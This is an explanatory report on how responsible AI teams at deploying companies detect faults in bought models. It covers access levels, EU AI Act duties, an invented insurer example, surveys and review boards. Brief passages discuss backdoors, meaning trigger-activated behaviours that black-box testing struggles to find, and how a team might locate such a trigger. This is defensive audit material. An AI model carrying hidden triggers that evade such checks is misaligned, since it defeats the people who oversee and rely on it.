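# What responsible AI teams inside deploying companies can and cannot catch

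## Deploying companies, their responsible AI teams and what they can see of a model

Most organizations that use artificial intelligence either buy a finished product or rent a model from the company that trained it and connect it to their own files. Many have also given someone the job of keeping that use from doing harm. A responsible AI team is whoever holds that job, whether a department, a committee or one compliance officer. Its members answer for the behaviour of a system that other companies made, and what they can find wrong with it depends heavily on how much of it they can examine.

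### From the developer to the end user

The developer trains the model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's responses fit the training data. After training, the weights determine how the model responds. The vendor sells a product that contains the model, which may be its own or another company's. The deploying company, or deployer, uses the product in its own business but did not train the underlying model. The end user is the employee or customer who types questions into the product.

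Real AI supply chains involve more organizations. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarizes doctors' visits. One organization trains a language model, and the app's maker fine-tunes it (trains it further on narrower material) with data from two hospitals, so four organizations are involved before any clinic buys the app.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) divides a rented model service into five layers: the model and its training, the machines that run it, the interface that takes requests and bills for them, the software that assembles the text the model receives, and the output. The assembled text usually contains more than the user's question, and can include standing instructions (the system prompt), passages fetched from a document store, and results from other programs. Usually the model's owner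 runs the first three layers and the application's builder runs the fourth. A company that buys a finished assistant may control only the documents it loads and what its staff do with the answers. It can see which model served a request only through the interface, and if it buys through a reseller, it has no ready way to verify that the model is the one advertised.

European law divides the AI supply chain differently, grouping developers and vendors together as "providers". The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the AI Act's definitions, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds an assistant on a rented model and runs it under its own brand can therefore legally be both a provider and a deployer without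 ever having seen the model's weights.

Companies seldom see far up this chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for the limit of a company's view, which tends to be the firms it has contracts with. Hopkins and colleagues represent the same idea as a graph. Each node is a model or dataset, each arrow is an operation that makes one component from another, and a company knows its suppliers only up to *m* steps back. For a buyer who knows only the vendor, *m* is one. If the fine-tuning data overlap with the base model's training data, the finished model may be overconfident on the shared part, and a buyer who cannot see the overlap has no reason to look for this problem.

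### What the team does

The work starts with an inventory of the AI systems the company runs, recording who owns each one, which model it uses and which decisions it affects. Compiling this is difficult because vendors also add AI features to software that the company bought years ago for something else.

Before a purchase, the team reads the vendor's documents, sends questions and tries to negotiate contract terms on testing, logs and notice of changes. It may have little evidence beyond the vendor's own claims. In hiring, where more than 250 commercial AI tools are on sale, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes employers who rely on the vendor's assurance of compliance, while the law assigns liability as if the employer controlled the tool.

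The company then tests the model on its own cases, monitors it after launch and handles incidents. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) describe practitioners who test for unequal results between groups, document how systems behave and build internal databases of failures that users report, though there is little evidence on firms that only buy AI. The interview guide in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes questions for deployers about how they decided a model was ready, how they monitor it and how they know when to roll it back, since monitoring leads to no action if a team can't answer that last question.

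Part of this will become a legal duty in the EU for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months where they control those logs. If they have reason to think that using the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The logging duty may be the awkward one, because most mid-market companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records,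 according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

### Levels of access

Researchers name levels of access to a model inconsistently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "grey-box" to mean partial access to a model's internals, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for a company that holds the logs, prompts and documents around someone else's model but no part of the model itself, which they consider the most common position in practice. It is clearer to describe access by listing what a team holds.

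Some teams hold only the vendor's documents. They can check whether the product's stated purpose matches the planned use and which groups or languages the vendor reports having tested, but they cannot verify the vendor's claims. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to come with clear instructions for deployers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models must provide documentation of the model to the EU's AI Office on request and to firms that build the model into their own systems. A company that buys the finished product belongs to neither group, but it can read the summary of training data that developers must publish, one of the duties listed in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

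Black-box access means only sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect the parts. They consider it a valuable minimum because the tests examine the actual system and can be repeated after the model changes. Casper and colleagues stress its limits. A finite set of queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions it cannot show that none does. Queries are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. And a tester who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether it reflects the model itself or a filter that the vendor has placed in front of it.

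Once a company puts a product into regular use, it gathers records that a tester lacks. These cover real questions, the passages the system fetched, the actions it took and the outcomes, such as customer complaints, successful appeals and disagreements with an auditor. With these records, a team can trace a bad answer back through the documents and instructions that fed it, and can replay the request with one component changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the text assembled for a request is usually lost unless someone logs it, and that the document store changes week by week. The recorded outcomes are also biased, since a customer who accepts a wrong answer does not complain.

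A company that downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and runs it on its own machines can inspect the model's internals. Its responsible AI team can compute how small changes to an input would shift the output, and use the results to guide a search for harmful inputs. The team can also examine the model's internal activity for signs of what it represents, or fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns. The copy stays fixed until the company replaces it. This work requires specialists, and Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect. A private installation doesn't always provide this access, because a vendor can place the weights on a customer's servers under a contract that forbids opening them.

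An investigator with both the weights and the training data can try to trace where a behaviour came from. Some techniques estimate which training examples pushed the model toward a given response, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators because in large models they are approximate and hard to reproduce. The data alone would reveal less since, as Cen and Alur note, the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the rest of the training process. In practice, almost nobody except the developer has both. Even outside evaluators of the most advanced models rarely, if ever, receive training data or internals, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reserves a detailed breakdown of the datasets for its third level of access and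 describes such arrangements as more experimental.

More access to a model does not bring more knowledge of how it is used. A developer with all the weights and training files still does not know which claims an insurer using the model wrongly refused last month. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that developers know their models' failure modes but not their uses, users know the reverse, and nobody has the complete picture.

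### Where a fault lies, and what it means to catch it

Model-level problems come from training and reach every customer, while deployment-level problems come from how one organization configures, connects or uses the model. The two can look identical from the outside. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial advisory firm whose assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training examples, a corrupted entry in the firm's document store, instructions that an attacker slipped into the input, or an update to the model. The firm can show that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, which suggests that the problem is in the model but does not prove it. Only the model's provider can look for poisoned examples in the training data.

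Vendors complicate the division. A fault introduced by a vendor's fine-tuning affects all of that vendor's customers but none of the developer's other customers. A badly written system prompt originates at the deployment level, but if the vendor wrote it, the deploying company may be unable to read or edit it.

Catching a fault can mean noticing a bad result, tracing its cause, repairing it or stopping the system. Noticing a bad result takes someone who knows what the right result was. Tracing the cause takes access to the component at fault, or at least the ability to rule out the others. Repair takes control over that component, and Hopkins and colleagues find that a supplier can make a change that no adjustment further down the chain will reverse. Stopping the system takes very little technical access, but it requires authority and some other way of getting the work done. Article 26 makes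 the deployer responsible for noticing faults and stopping the system, but not for explaining or repairing the fault.

### An invented example: the insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer buys a claims assistant from a vendor that built it on a language model rented from a developer. The assistant reads a claim, looks up the policy terms in files the insurer has loaded, and recommends that a human handler pay or refuse it. The company, the faults and the figures are invented.

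The assistant has three faults. First, its files still contain the old booklet, although the insurer raised its limit for burst-pipe damage from €5,000 to €8,000 in January. Second, it is less accurate on claims in Spanish. Third, it recommends refusing any claim that mentions a particular repair firm, whether or not the claim is honest, because the vendor fine-tuned the model on old fraud files in which that firm often appeared. The first fault is deployment-level, the third is model-level, and the second could be either.

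| What the team holds | Outdated booklet | Lower accuracy in Spanish | Refusals tied to one repair firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor documents only | Nothing | Perhaps a missing entry in the list of tested languages | Nothing, unless the vendor knows and discloses it |
| Black-box access | A wrong limit, if the tester knows the new one | A measurable gap on matched claims | Very probably nothing |
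| Own logs and outcomes | The file behind the wrong answer | The gap in live claims, and whether document search contributes | An odd refusal, if a customer appeals |
| Weights without training data | Nothing more | Whether further training on Spanish claims narrows the gap | A chance of finding the trigger by directed search |
| Weights and training data | Nothing more | How little Spanish the model learned from | The fraud files themselves |

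The booklet is the easy case. A handler notices the wrong limit, and staff check the log to find which file the assistant fetched, then replace it. The insurer can do all four tasks, and access to the model's weights would not help.

To measure the Spanish gap, the team needs past claims with known correct decisions. Suppose the assistant gets 94 percent right on 400 English claims and 86 percent on 400 Spanish ones. The 8-point gap is almost four times its standard error of about 2.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 50 claims in each language, the standard error would be about 6 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence. Next, the team gives the assistant the correct policy passage, bypassing the document search. If the gap closes, the search was failing on Spanish questions, and the insurer may be able to fix it by loading translated files. If the gap stays, the cause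 is in the model or in something the vendor has built around it, and the team cannot trace it further. The insurer can still protect customers by sending Spanish claims to Spanish-speaking handlers, though this does not change the model.

The refusals are hard to catch, mostly because claims that mention the repair firm are rare. If 3 claims in 40,000 mention it, a random test of 1,000 claims has about a 7 percent chance of including even one. For a 95 percent chance, the team would have to test roughly 40,000 claims, a full year's worth in this example, and a single wrong refusal among them would look like an ordinary error.

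An appeal may reveal a faulty recommendation. The team can then rerun that claim, deleting one sentence at a time, and find that the recommendation changes when the firm's name is removed. This identifies the trigger, but the team can't trace the fault to the fraud files, which it has never seen. It can suspend the assistant if it has that authority. It can also add a rule that sends every claim naming the firm to a human, but the rule doesn't cover other names that the model may have picked up from the same files. The insurer has to ask the vendor for a list of those names and for retraining.

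## Where the team sits and what resources it has

When a customer appeals an odd refusal, someone at the insurer has to notice that it is odd and spend an afternoon rerunning the claim. Whether anyone does depends largely on where the company's responsible AI team sits and how much time it has. Researchers know a fair amount about both at companies that build AI, but much less at companies that buy it.

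### What the research covers

The broadest account is an August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, which covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who do this work in industry. They started from 45 papers they already knew and ran keyword searches in four computer science databases and in broader ones such as PubMed, where they often stopped after the first 300 results. They then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new, and stopped collecting in August 2025. They excluded studies of public bodies unless people from industry also took part. The reviewers were partly describing their own field, since five of the nine work at Microsoft Research and all nine have written papers that met the review's criteria.

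Most of the evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, who can describe the obstacles they ran into but can't report faults they never noticed. The reviewers count 106 interview studies, with 27 participants on average. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and two used controlled experiments.

The evidence is also mostly Western. Only nine papers include participants from Asia. The reviewers put the share of studies with American participants at about 80 percent in one passage and 38 percent in another. These figures are hard to reconcile, but Americans are the largest national group under either one.

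The research gaps are wider for deploying companies. Most of the studies concern predictive systems, which score or classify things such as loan applications, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to generative AI. Researchers paid relatively little attention to supply chains. Procurement professionals, compliance officers and legal teams do much of the responsible AI work in a company that buys its AI, but the reviewers list them among the roles that researchers have neglected.

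A few of the studies the review cites come closer to covering companies that buy AI. They include an ethnography of hiring algorithms, a study of how telepsychiatry platforms in India are built and used, and a 2021 study of small businesses and startups by Crockett and colleagues. Participants in the 2021 study saw the point of testing for bias but had little capacity for it while their businesses were struggling to survive. Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 top executives in the US and Europe in 2024 and found that their companies struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology firms, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of the work. Deng and colleagues also single out a small group of studies in finance, human resources and healthcare, where organizations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to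 do it.

### From lone advocates to job titles

A decade ago few companies had anyone working on responsible AI, and most of the first people to do it took on the role without being assigned it. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who did this work, focusing on major companies that develop or use AI. The interviewees' most common complaints were that nobody was accountable for results, that incentives were misaligned and that decision-makers acted only under outside pressure. Some organizations had begun to look for problems before the public found them, but this was not yet widespread. At a workshop on the early findings, participants' recommendations included letting people at several levels veto a system.

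Rakova and colleagues borrow the term "tempered radicals" from management research to describe employees who change a company through persistent small steps. Such an employee can find a serious fault, but a company can't count on employing one.

In the papers from 2019 to 2022 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, developers discovered bias "by happenstance" or started an informal check after a chat at the water cooler. The papers from 2023 on describe engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts who have responsible AI in their job descriptions, as well as steering committees and regular procedures for fairness testing. Some leading firms have also added responsible AI criteria to procurement, so a tool must meet a risk threshold before anyone uses it. This may be the most useful change for a deploying company, because a buyer has more bargaining power before it signs a contract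 than after.

Resources for responsible AI work have not kept up with the job titles. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. That shows the complaint is common, but not how serious the shortage is, and people who do this work naturally want bigger budgets for it. The details are more persuasive. Product teams often set practitioners' timetables, and participants in two recent studies said they had done only surface-level bias checks when they could have gone deeper. Managers tend to assign engineers and data scientists to the product first. Policy and design specialists are scarce, and those who are hired often have little job security.

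More than 120 papers also report gaps in expertise, even among people formally responsible for the work. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what each one measured, then picked some to justify the model. In another, participants deleted the column for sex from the data and treated the problem as solved, although other columns can carry much of the same information. A team working this way could test the insurer's Spanish claims and conclude that nothing was wrong.

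Buyers have some influence over how well their vendors staff responsible AI work. In two of the reviewed studies, explainability work gained support inside the companies once customers were visibly asking for it. A deploying company that sends its vendor a hard question may help the vendor's responsible AI team get time to answer it.

### Legal, privacy, IT or the business itself

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), published by the IAPP and Credo AI, a seller of AI governance software, has the most detailed figures on where these teams sit. More than 670 people in 45 countries answered its survey in spring 2024, and 65 percent of them worked for organizations headquartered in North America. Twenty-two percent said the privacy function had primary responsibility for AI governance, and another 22 percent said legal and compliance did. IT followed with 17 percent, data governance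 with 10, ethics and compliance with 6 and security with 5. Nobody named marketing or human resources, although hiring is one of the areas where companies buy the most AI tools. The IAPP's focus on privacy probably inflates that function's share, and the sample mixes companies that develop AI with companies that only use it.

Little research directly compares responsible AI teams that sit in different parts of a company, so one has to look at how companies route contracts, test results and complaints to infer what each team hears about.

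A legal department hears about a purchase early, while the terms are still open, because someone has to approve the contract. As early as 2018, the legal and data protection department at the staffing company Randstad, one of the IAPP's case studies, was the first to spot the legal implications of more advanced analytics, and it then brought in IT. Once a product is running, though, lawyers tend to hear about faults after they have become disputes. In the insurer's case, a legal department might learn about the refusals tied to the repair firm only after several customers had hired lawyers.

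Privacy teams have another way to hear about new projects early, because many companies already require an impact assessment before a project can use personal data. The IAPP describes organizations adding questions about AI to the same form. This brings in a large share of new projects with little extra work, but it works less well for systems that involve no personal data and for faults unrelated to privacy. The insurer's outdated policy booklet, for example, contains no personal data, and the form would give nobody a reason to check whether the booklet's limits were current.

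A risk department sees projects side by side and can rank them. Mastercard focuses its data scientists' attention on higher-risk uses. It screens AI as part of its wider risk process and sends anything potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders. The weak point of any such arrangement is that reviewers depend on what project owners write down. A manager who does not realize that a software update added an AI feature will not register it.

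Data scientists and IT staff can rerun a claim, read a log or measure a gap in accuracy, which the other departments mostly cannot do. They may hear about consequences late, because customers complain to the service desk. They may also be checking a system that they or their colleagues chose and configured.

The people closest to the faults work in the business. A claims handler who knows the new limit for burst pipes can spot the error on the first claim it affects. But handlers have a queue to clear, and each one sees only a small part of it. A handler who corrects one wrong limit and moves on has protected one customer, while colleagues may be approving the same mistake. A central office can more easily see that the errors share a cause, if someone reports them.

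The Canadian telecoms company TELUS tries to combine the two. Its central Data & Trust Office works with specially trained "data stewards", whom executives appoint in each part of the company. Any employee can also join a group that tests AI systems for weaknesses before release and looks for ways to fix them. Some of the models come from outside suppliers, but TELUS hosts them on its own platform. The case study is the company's own account and does not report how many faults were found. According to Rakova and colleagues' summary, Bamberger and Mulligan recommended a similar design for corporate privacy work: a place on the board's agenda, a specialist who works across departments, and expertise inside the business units.

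Reporting lines affect what happens to a team's findings. In the IAPP survey, the most senior AI governance employee ultimately reported to the general counsel at 23 percent of organizations, to the chief executive at 17 percent and to the chief information officer at 14 percent. Where IT led AI governance, the share reporting to the chief information officer was 43 percent. If that officer also sponsored the purchase of an AI product, the team must report problems with it first to the person who has the most reason to doubt them.

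### Work that nobody claims

A company can have a responsible AI team on its organization chart that other employees rarely deal with. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, recruited from the researchers' own networks. Seven worked at firms that sell software as a service and two at social media companies, so the sample leans toward technology businesses. All 15 organizations used AI in their core operations.

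Ten interviewees described departments that worked in isolation from one another, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Compliance teams were often cut off from the operations they were supposed to oversee. Some interviewees said that departments wanted someone else to handle AI compliance, especially the paperwork. Staff in areas such as marketing and business development tended to think that the compliance department or the outside supplier was accountable. Three interviewees said their organizations had formed councils or steering committees to deal with the problem.

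In a deploying company, a fault can persist even though several people have seen part of it. A sales manager may assume that the vendor tested the product in Spanish, while the compliance officer assumes that the sales manager asked the vendor about it. McCormack and colleagues' interviewees described bias testing as informal and dependent on an individual taking an interest. Some had identified bias but felt unable to act, because leaders had dismissed earlier concerns or because they expected resistance. The company can then have no record of a fault that its own employees noticed.

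Pay can make matters worse. Interviewees said that bonuses often depended on meeting company objectives, which could include getting a system certified. That gives employees a financial reason to help the system pass. Only a small group was interviewed, but more staff or a better committee would not remove such an incentive.

Employees may also decide that the process doesn't apply to them. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organization that was introducing responsible AI procedures. They also interviewed two members of its governance team and three data scientists. The governance team had put considerable effort into templates, workflows and training, but responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings the researchers attended.

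One data scientist filled in the template section that traced her data sources, which helped with her immediate task, but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her. Another team completed them after the fact to show clients that it had complied. A governance office reading that team's forms would have seen a complete file and could not have told from it that the answers had never influenced the work.

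The researchers could not record the meetings, and they studied only one organization, which employs its own data scientists. But the attitude they describe could easily be stronger in a company that buys its AI. Data scientists know that what they built is a model, while a department head who subscribes to a scheduling tool may never have thought of it as AI and so might easily ignore a form about "your model".

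Nahar and colleagues then tried to change this attitude by using a language model to write short, surprising stories about harm that a practitioner's own kind of system might cause. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and came up with five times as many new categories of harm. The result suggests that some of the indifference comes from dull material and can change. But the study measured how many harms people could imagine, and a team still has to check whether any of them occur in the product.

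### Budget and headcount

The IAPP's 2024 survey also has the most detailed spending figures. Sixty-four percent of respondents called their AI governance budget less than sufficient for their organization's obligations and objectives, 18 percent called it sufficient or better, and the rest were unsure. Depending on which function led the work, between 48 and 71 percent of organizations had a budget of less than $100,000. That amount might not cover one experienced specialist's salary, although some salaries probably come out of other budgets.

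Satisfaction with budgets rose only slightly with their size until they passed $5 million, above which 62 percent of respondents considered the money sufficient. No more than 6 percent of organizations had that much, whichever of the six most common functions led the work. Larger organizations also tended to have larger budgets, so a mid-sized insurer or hospital can learn little from that group.

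Headcount is harder to pin down because the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* interprets one set of answers in two ways. Respondents gave the number of people "needed for AI governance in the next year", and the average was 9.8. The report describes this in one place as the total number of people an organization will have to assign to the work, and in another as additional staff. A company that already has seven people would need about three more under the first interpretation and about ten more under the second. Only 8 percent of organizations were recruiting AI governance professionals at the time, so most of the people needed would presumably come from other jobs inside the company.

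Many of the people on these teams come from privacy. In the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*, 80 percent of respondents had taken on an additional responsibility alongside their privacy job, and 68 percent of those, or about 54 percent of all respondents, had taken on AI governance. Privacy teams also seem to be shrinking. ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, found in its 2026 State of Privacy survey that the median privacy team had fallen from eight people to five in a year. Forty-seven percent of respondents said technical roles on their teams were understaffed, and half expected a smaller budget in the following 12 months. The two surveys reached different people and do not track the same companies, but together they suggest that in many organizations the AI work has gone to a team with fewer people than before.

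The shortage of technical skills is the more serious one for finding faults in bought models. A privacy lawyer can learn to ask a vendor about testing in each language, but it takes different training to run 400 past claims per language through the product and decide whether an 8-point gap between languages means anything.

The IAPP ran its next governance survey from April to June 2025, putting 74 questions to its members and receiving more than 600 responses from 45 countries. In *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) argue that digital risks now cut across privacy, security and AI, and that separate teams may be inadequate to handle them. The IAPP left closer analysis of team sizes and budgets to later publications, so the spring 2024 figures are best read as describing companies early in their adoption of generative AI.

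### What surveys of confidence leave out

Newer surveys tend to cover who is in charge of AI. KPMG's third-quarter survey for 2026 found that 54 percent of organizations worldwide, and 64 percent in the UK, place accountability for AI with their top executives, according to *KPMG: UK firms pivot AI focus to governance and resilience* (2026), a Datatech Times article based on KPMG's announcement. KPMG sells advice on AI governance, Credo AI sells software for it, and the IAPP sells a certificate in it, so all three benefit when companies regard the subject as important and their own efforts as unfinished. This may affect which questions they ask and which answers they publicize, but it is no reason to discard their numbers.

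An executive can be accountable for AI without employing anyone to examine it. In the IAPP data, companies whose most senior AI governance employee was a top executive generally had less mature programs, while those with more mature programs tended to have a vice president or senior manager in that role. KPMG's 54 percent could therefore include both companies that take AI governance very seriously and companies that have not yet given the work to anyone else.

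The IAPP judges where a team should sit by how confident respondents were that their organization could comply with the EU's AI Act. Overall, 52 percent were somewhat or totally confident. The share was 67 percent where privacy led the work, 74 percent where ethics and compliance led it, and 36 percent where IT did. The IAPP concludes that privacy and ethics departments are better suited to lead the work.

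The figures only weakly support that conclusion. Organizations where ethics and compliance led had 43,460 employees on average, against 24,565 for the whole sample, so size may explain part of the difference. Organizations where IT led were less likely to use AI. People may also be more confident when they know less about what could go wrong. Among respondents in audit and internal control, 38 percent said they were "not at all confident", compared with 14 percent overall. The IAPP takes this as a sign that audit departments are poor candidates to lead, but it could equally mean that these respondents had looked harder for problems because checking is their job.

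None of these surveys measures how many faults a team found. Most organizations would struggle to say, because 61 percent of the IAPP's respondents named a lack of tangible metrics as a challenge in reporting on AI governance. Even a count would be ambiguous. If one insurer's team logs 30 faults in a year and another's logs 3, the second insurer may have bought a better product, or its team may hardly be looking. An executive's answer also can't include bias that an employee saw and decided not to mention.

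To learn what a team catches, a company would have to record each fault, who found it, when, and what changed as a result. It would also have to include faults the team missed that customers, auditors or the vendor found later. A more direct method is to plant errors. The insurer could slip 20 claims with deliberately wrong recommendations into the normal workflow, with safeguards so that no real customer is affected, and see how many its staff report. If they report 12, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, though with so few claims the true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 percent. The estimate would also apply only to the kinds of error the insurer planted.

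## Eight review boards and the power to stop a system

A claims handler who spots a wrong recommendation can report it, but usually can't take the assistant out of service. In many organizations, a review board makes that decision. The board is an internal committee that examines AI systems before launch and sometimes afterwards. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 practitioners between July and September 2023 for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). Eight of them worked at organizations that had such a board.

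The sample of 17 is small and mixed, with eight interviewees from industry and three each from government, universities and nonprofits. Seven of them trained models themselves, and the researchers do not separate boards that review bought products from boards that review an organization's own. The researchers recruited partly at a conference on algorithmic fairness, and they chose technical staff over managers, who might have known about reviews that the technical staff never saw. The interviews are also old. Only three interviewees talked about using generative AI, and the interviews took place before the EU agreed on the AI Act.

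### How the boards differed

| Board | Members | What it reviews | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and nonprofit representatives | Depends on the risk | Quarterly | Board has no decision power |
| Technology | At least one technical member and one who looks at social effects | Documents | During the release process | Board has no decision power |
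| Health A | One-third from leadership, such as a lead data scientist or director | Everything | During the release process | Majority vote |
| Health B | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Documents | Monthly | Unanimous vote |
| Health C | A regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, with others as needed | Everything | Monthly, between meetings and during releases | Co-chairs |
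| Health D | Clinicians | What developers ask it to review | In writing, at no fixed time | Board has no decision power |
| Finance A and B | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Everything, in more depth where the risk is higher | In writing, at no fixed time | Consensus |

Five of the eight boards had the power to approve or stop a system, all of them in health or finance. Hadley and colleagues suggest that corporate culture may explain this, which is plausible, since both sectors had strict internal controls long before they had AI. But the study included only one government board and one technology board, too few to show what is typical of those sectors.

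The voting rule also affects what a board will stop. Suppose only one member of the insurer's board, a statistician, understands why an 8-point accuracy gap on Spanish claims matters. If approval must be unanimous, she can block the launch alone. If it takes a majority, she has to persuade about half the board, and if the co-chairs decide, she has to persuade them.

An organization whose board cannot stop a system may still have one person who can. The government organization had an official who could approve or refuse an algorithm. Both finance organizations had such a person as well as a board, and they were the only two in the study that used external audits. Interviewees liked the speed and clear responsibility of a single decision-maker, but worried about that person's workload, conflicts of interest and gaps in knowledge, and about what would happen when the person left.

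Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers. Two of these had more volunteers than they needed, while another struggled to finish reviews on time because members put their main jobs first. Nobody from procurement appears in any of the eight descriptions, which suggests that the boards did not mostly review purchases.

Hospitals and universities often have another committee, the institutional review board, which approves research on human subjects. None of the interviewees considered it sufficient for AI. Data projects are often exempt from its review, and it was never meant to monitor a product in daily use.

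### From registration to a decision

A review begins when someone registers a tool. Batchelder and Dale (2026) describe the process at North Country Hospital, a small hospital in Vermont, in a sponsored article that the American Hospital Association published for trustees. The request form covers the vendor, the expected benefits and risks, the data involved, the cost, the human oversight and the name of a business owner. The committee then classifies the tool as, for example, clinical, administrative or potentially low-risk, and sends the vendor a questionnaire.

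A tool's risk rating determines how much attention it gets. The University of Chicago's health system triages every submission by risk before evaluating it, according to Dyrda (2026), in *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product*. University Hospitals in Cleveland planned to approve some uses automatically where it saw no material risk, its chief information officer said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won't leave behind in 2026*. The German software company SAP, a developer and vendor, applies a broader rule, classifying any use that processes personal data as high-risk. Under SAP's rule, the insurer's claims assistant would be high-risk. Under a looser rule, it might pass as low-risk if the project owner wrote that it only makes recommendations and a human decides.

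At UCI Health in California, data scientists and AI researchers vet the vendor's answers on privacy, transparency and bias before the committee sees the proposal, according to *Who gets to say, 'yes,' to AI at UCI Health?* in Becker's Hospital Review. This seems a better use of a committee's time than asking a chief nurse and a lawyer to judge a validation study themselves.

Some organizations also test the product. According to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, UW Health requires every predictive model its committee oversees, whether bought or built in-house, to be checked against the health system's own data. Duke Health adds a silent evaluation, in which the model runs on current cases before anyone uses its output in care. This evaluation is one of four phases in the framework that *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias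 in healthcare* describes.

Finally, the board approves the tool, refuses it, attaches conditions or sends it back. Some of the boards that Hadley and colleagues studied used scores or thresholds, and some reviewed a system at several checkpoints so that developers could fix problems between reviews. At one finance organization, low-risk approvals were nearly instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month. At one health organization, a tool that would work inside electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

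A board that reads only documents, like Health B and the technology board, can notice that a vendor never tested its product in Spanish, but it can't notice an error that the vendor never found. In the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the chief executive of Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals, described a tool that summarized clinical notes. A nurse had written that housekeeping had turned over a room, and the tool reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A vendor questionnaire is unlikely to reveal that mistake. Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, built its own checking tools because many vendors had no robust way to validate or monitor a model on its data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems shift AI governance as use grows*.

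A board that reviews only on request, as at Health D, hears from people who already suspect they need advice, but the riskier projects may belong to people who don't. It helps to require that everything come to the board, and Hackensack Meridian Health has such a rule, which explicitly includes vendors' products. But the rule still misses AI that arrives inside products nobody thinks to govern, a problem health system leaders described to DHInsights.

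Committees also deliberately exclude some systems. UW Health's committee doesn't necessarily oversee AI inside a medical device that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, if the hospital can't modify the model and its performance is well characterized. That saves time on products a regulator has already examined. But the hospital can't repair such a model either, so the decision whether to use it at all matters more.

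### What the boards counted as success

Four of the eight boards had no settled measure of success. Health A counted approvals and issues caught before deployment, and Health C counted registered tools, reviews and their outcomes. One finance board tracked overdue findings, and the other looked at the absence of public failures. No interviewee could name a threshold for good performance.

None of these measures gives a catch rate, because none shows how many faults there were to catch. Approvals go up when a company buys more software or when its board gets laxer. Overdue findings show whether people act on what the board tells them, but a board that finds no faults will have no overdue findings. An absence of public failures may mean only that nobody outside the company noticed any. The insurer's hidden rule against one repair firm affects three claims a year, so a board could approve the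 assistant and go a long time without a public failure.

The number of issues caught before launch comes closest to measuring what a review board catches. Suppose an insurer's board catches nine faults before launch and three more surface during the following year. The board caught 9 of the 12 known faults, or 75 percent, but the true rate is lower if any remain undiscovered. The figure would also rise if the company stopped looking for faults after launch, because it would find fewer of the ones the board missed.

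Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance. They base this on the fact that people with boards used them, and that seven of the interviewees without one thought a board was promising. This shows that practitioners like the idea, but none of them could demonstrate how many faults a board had stopped.

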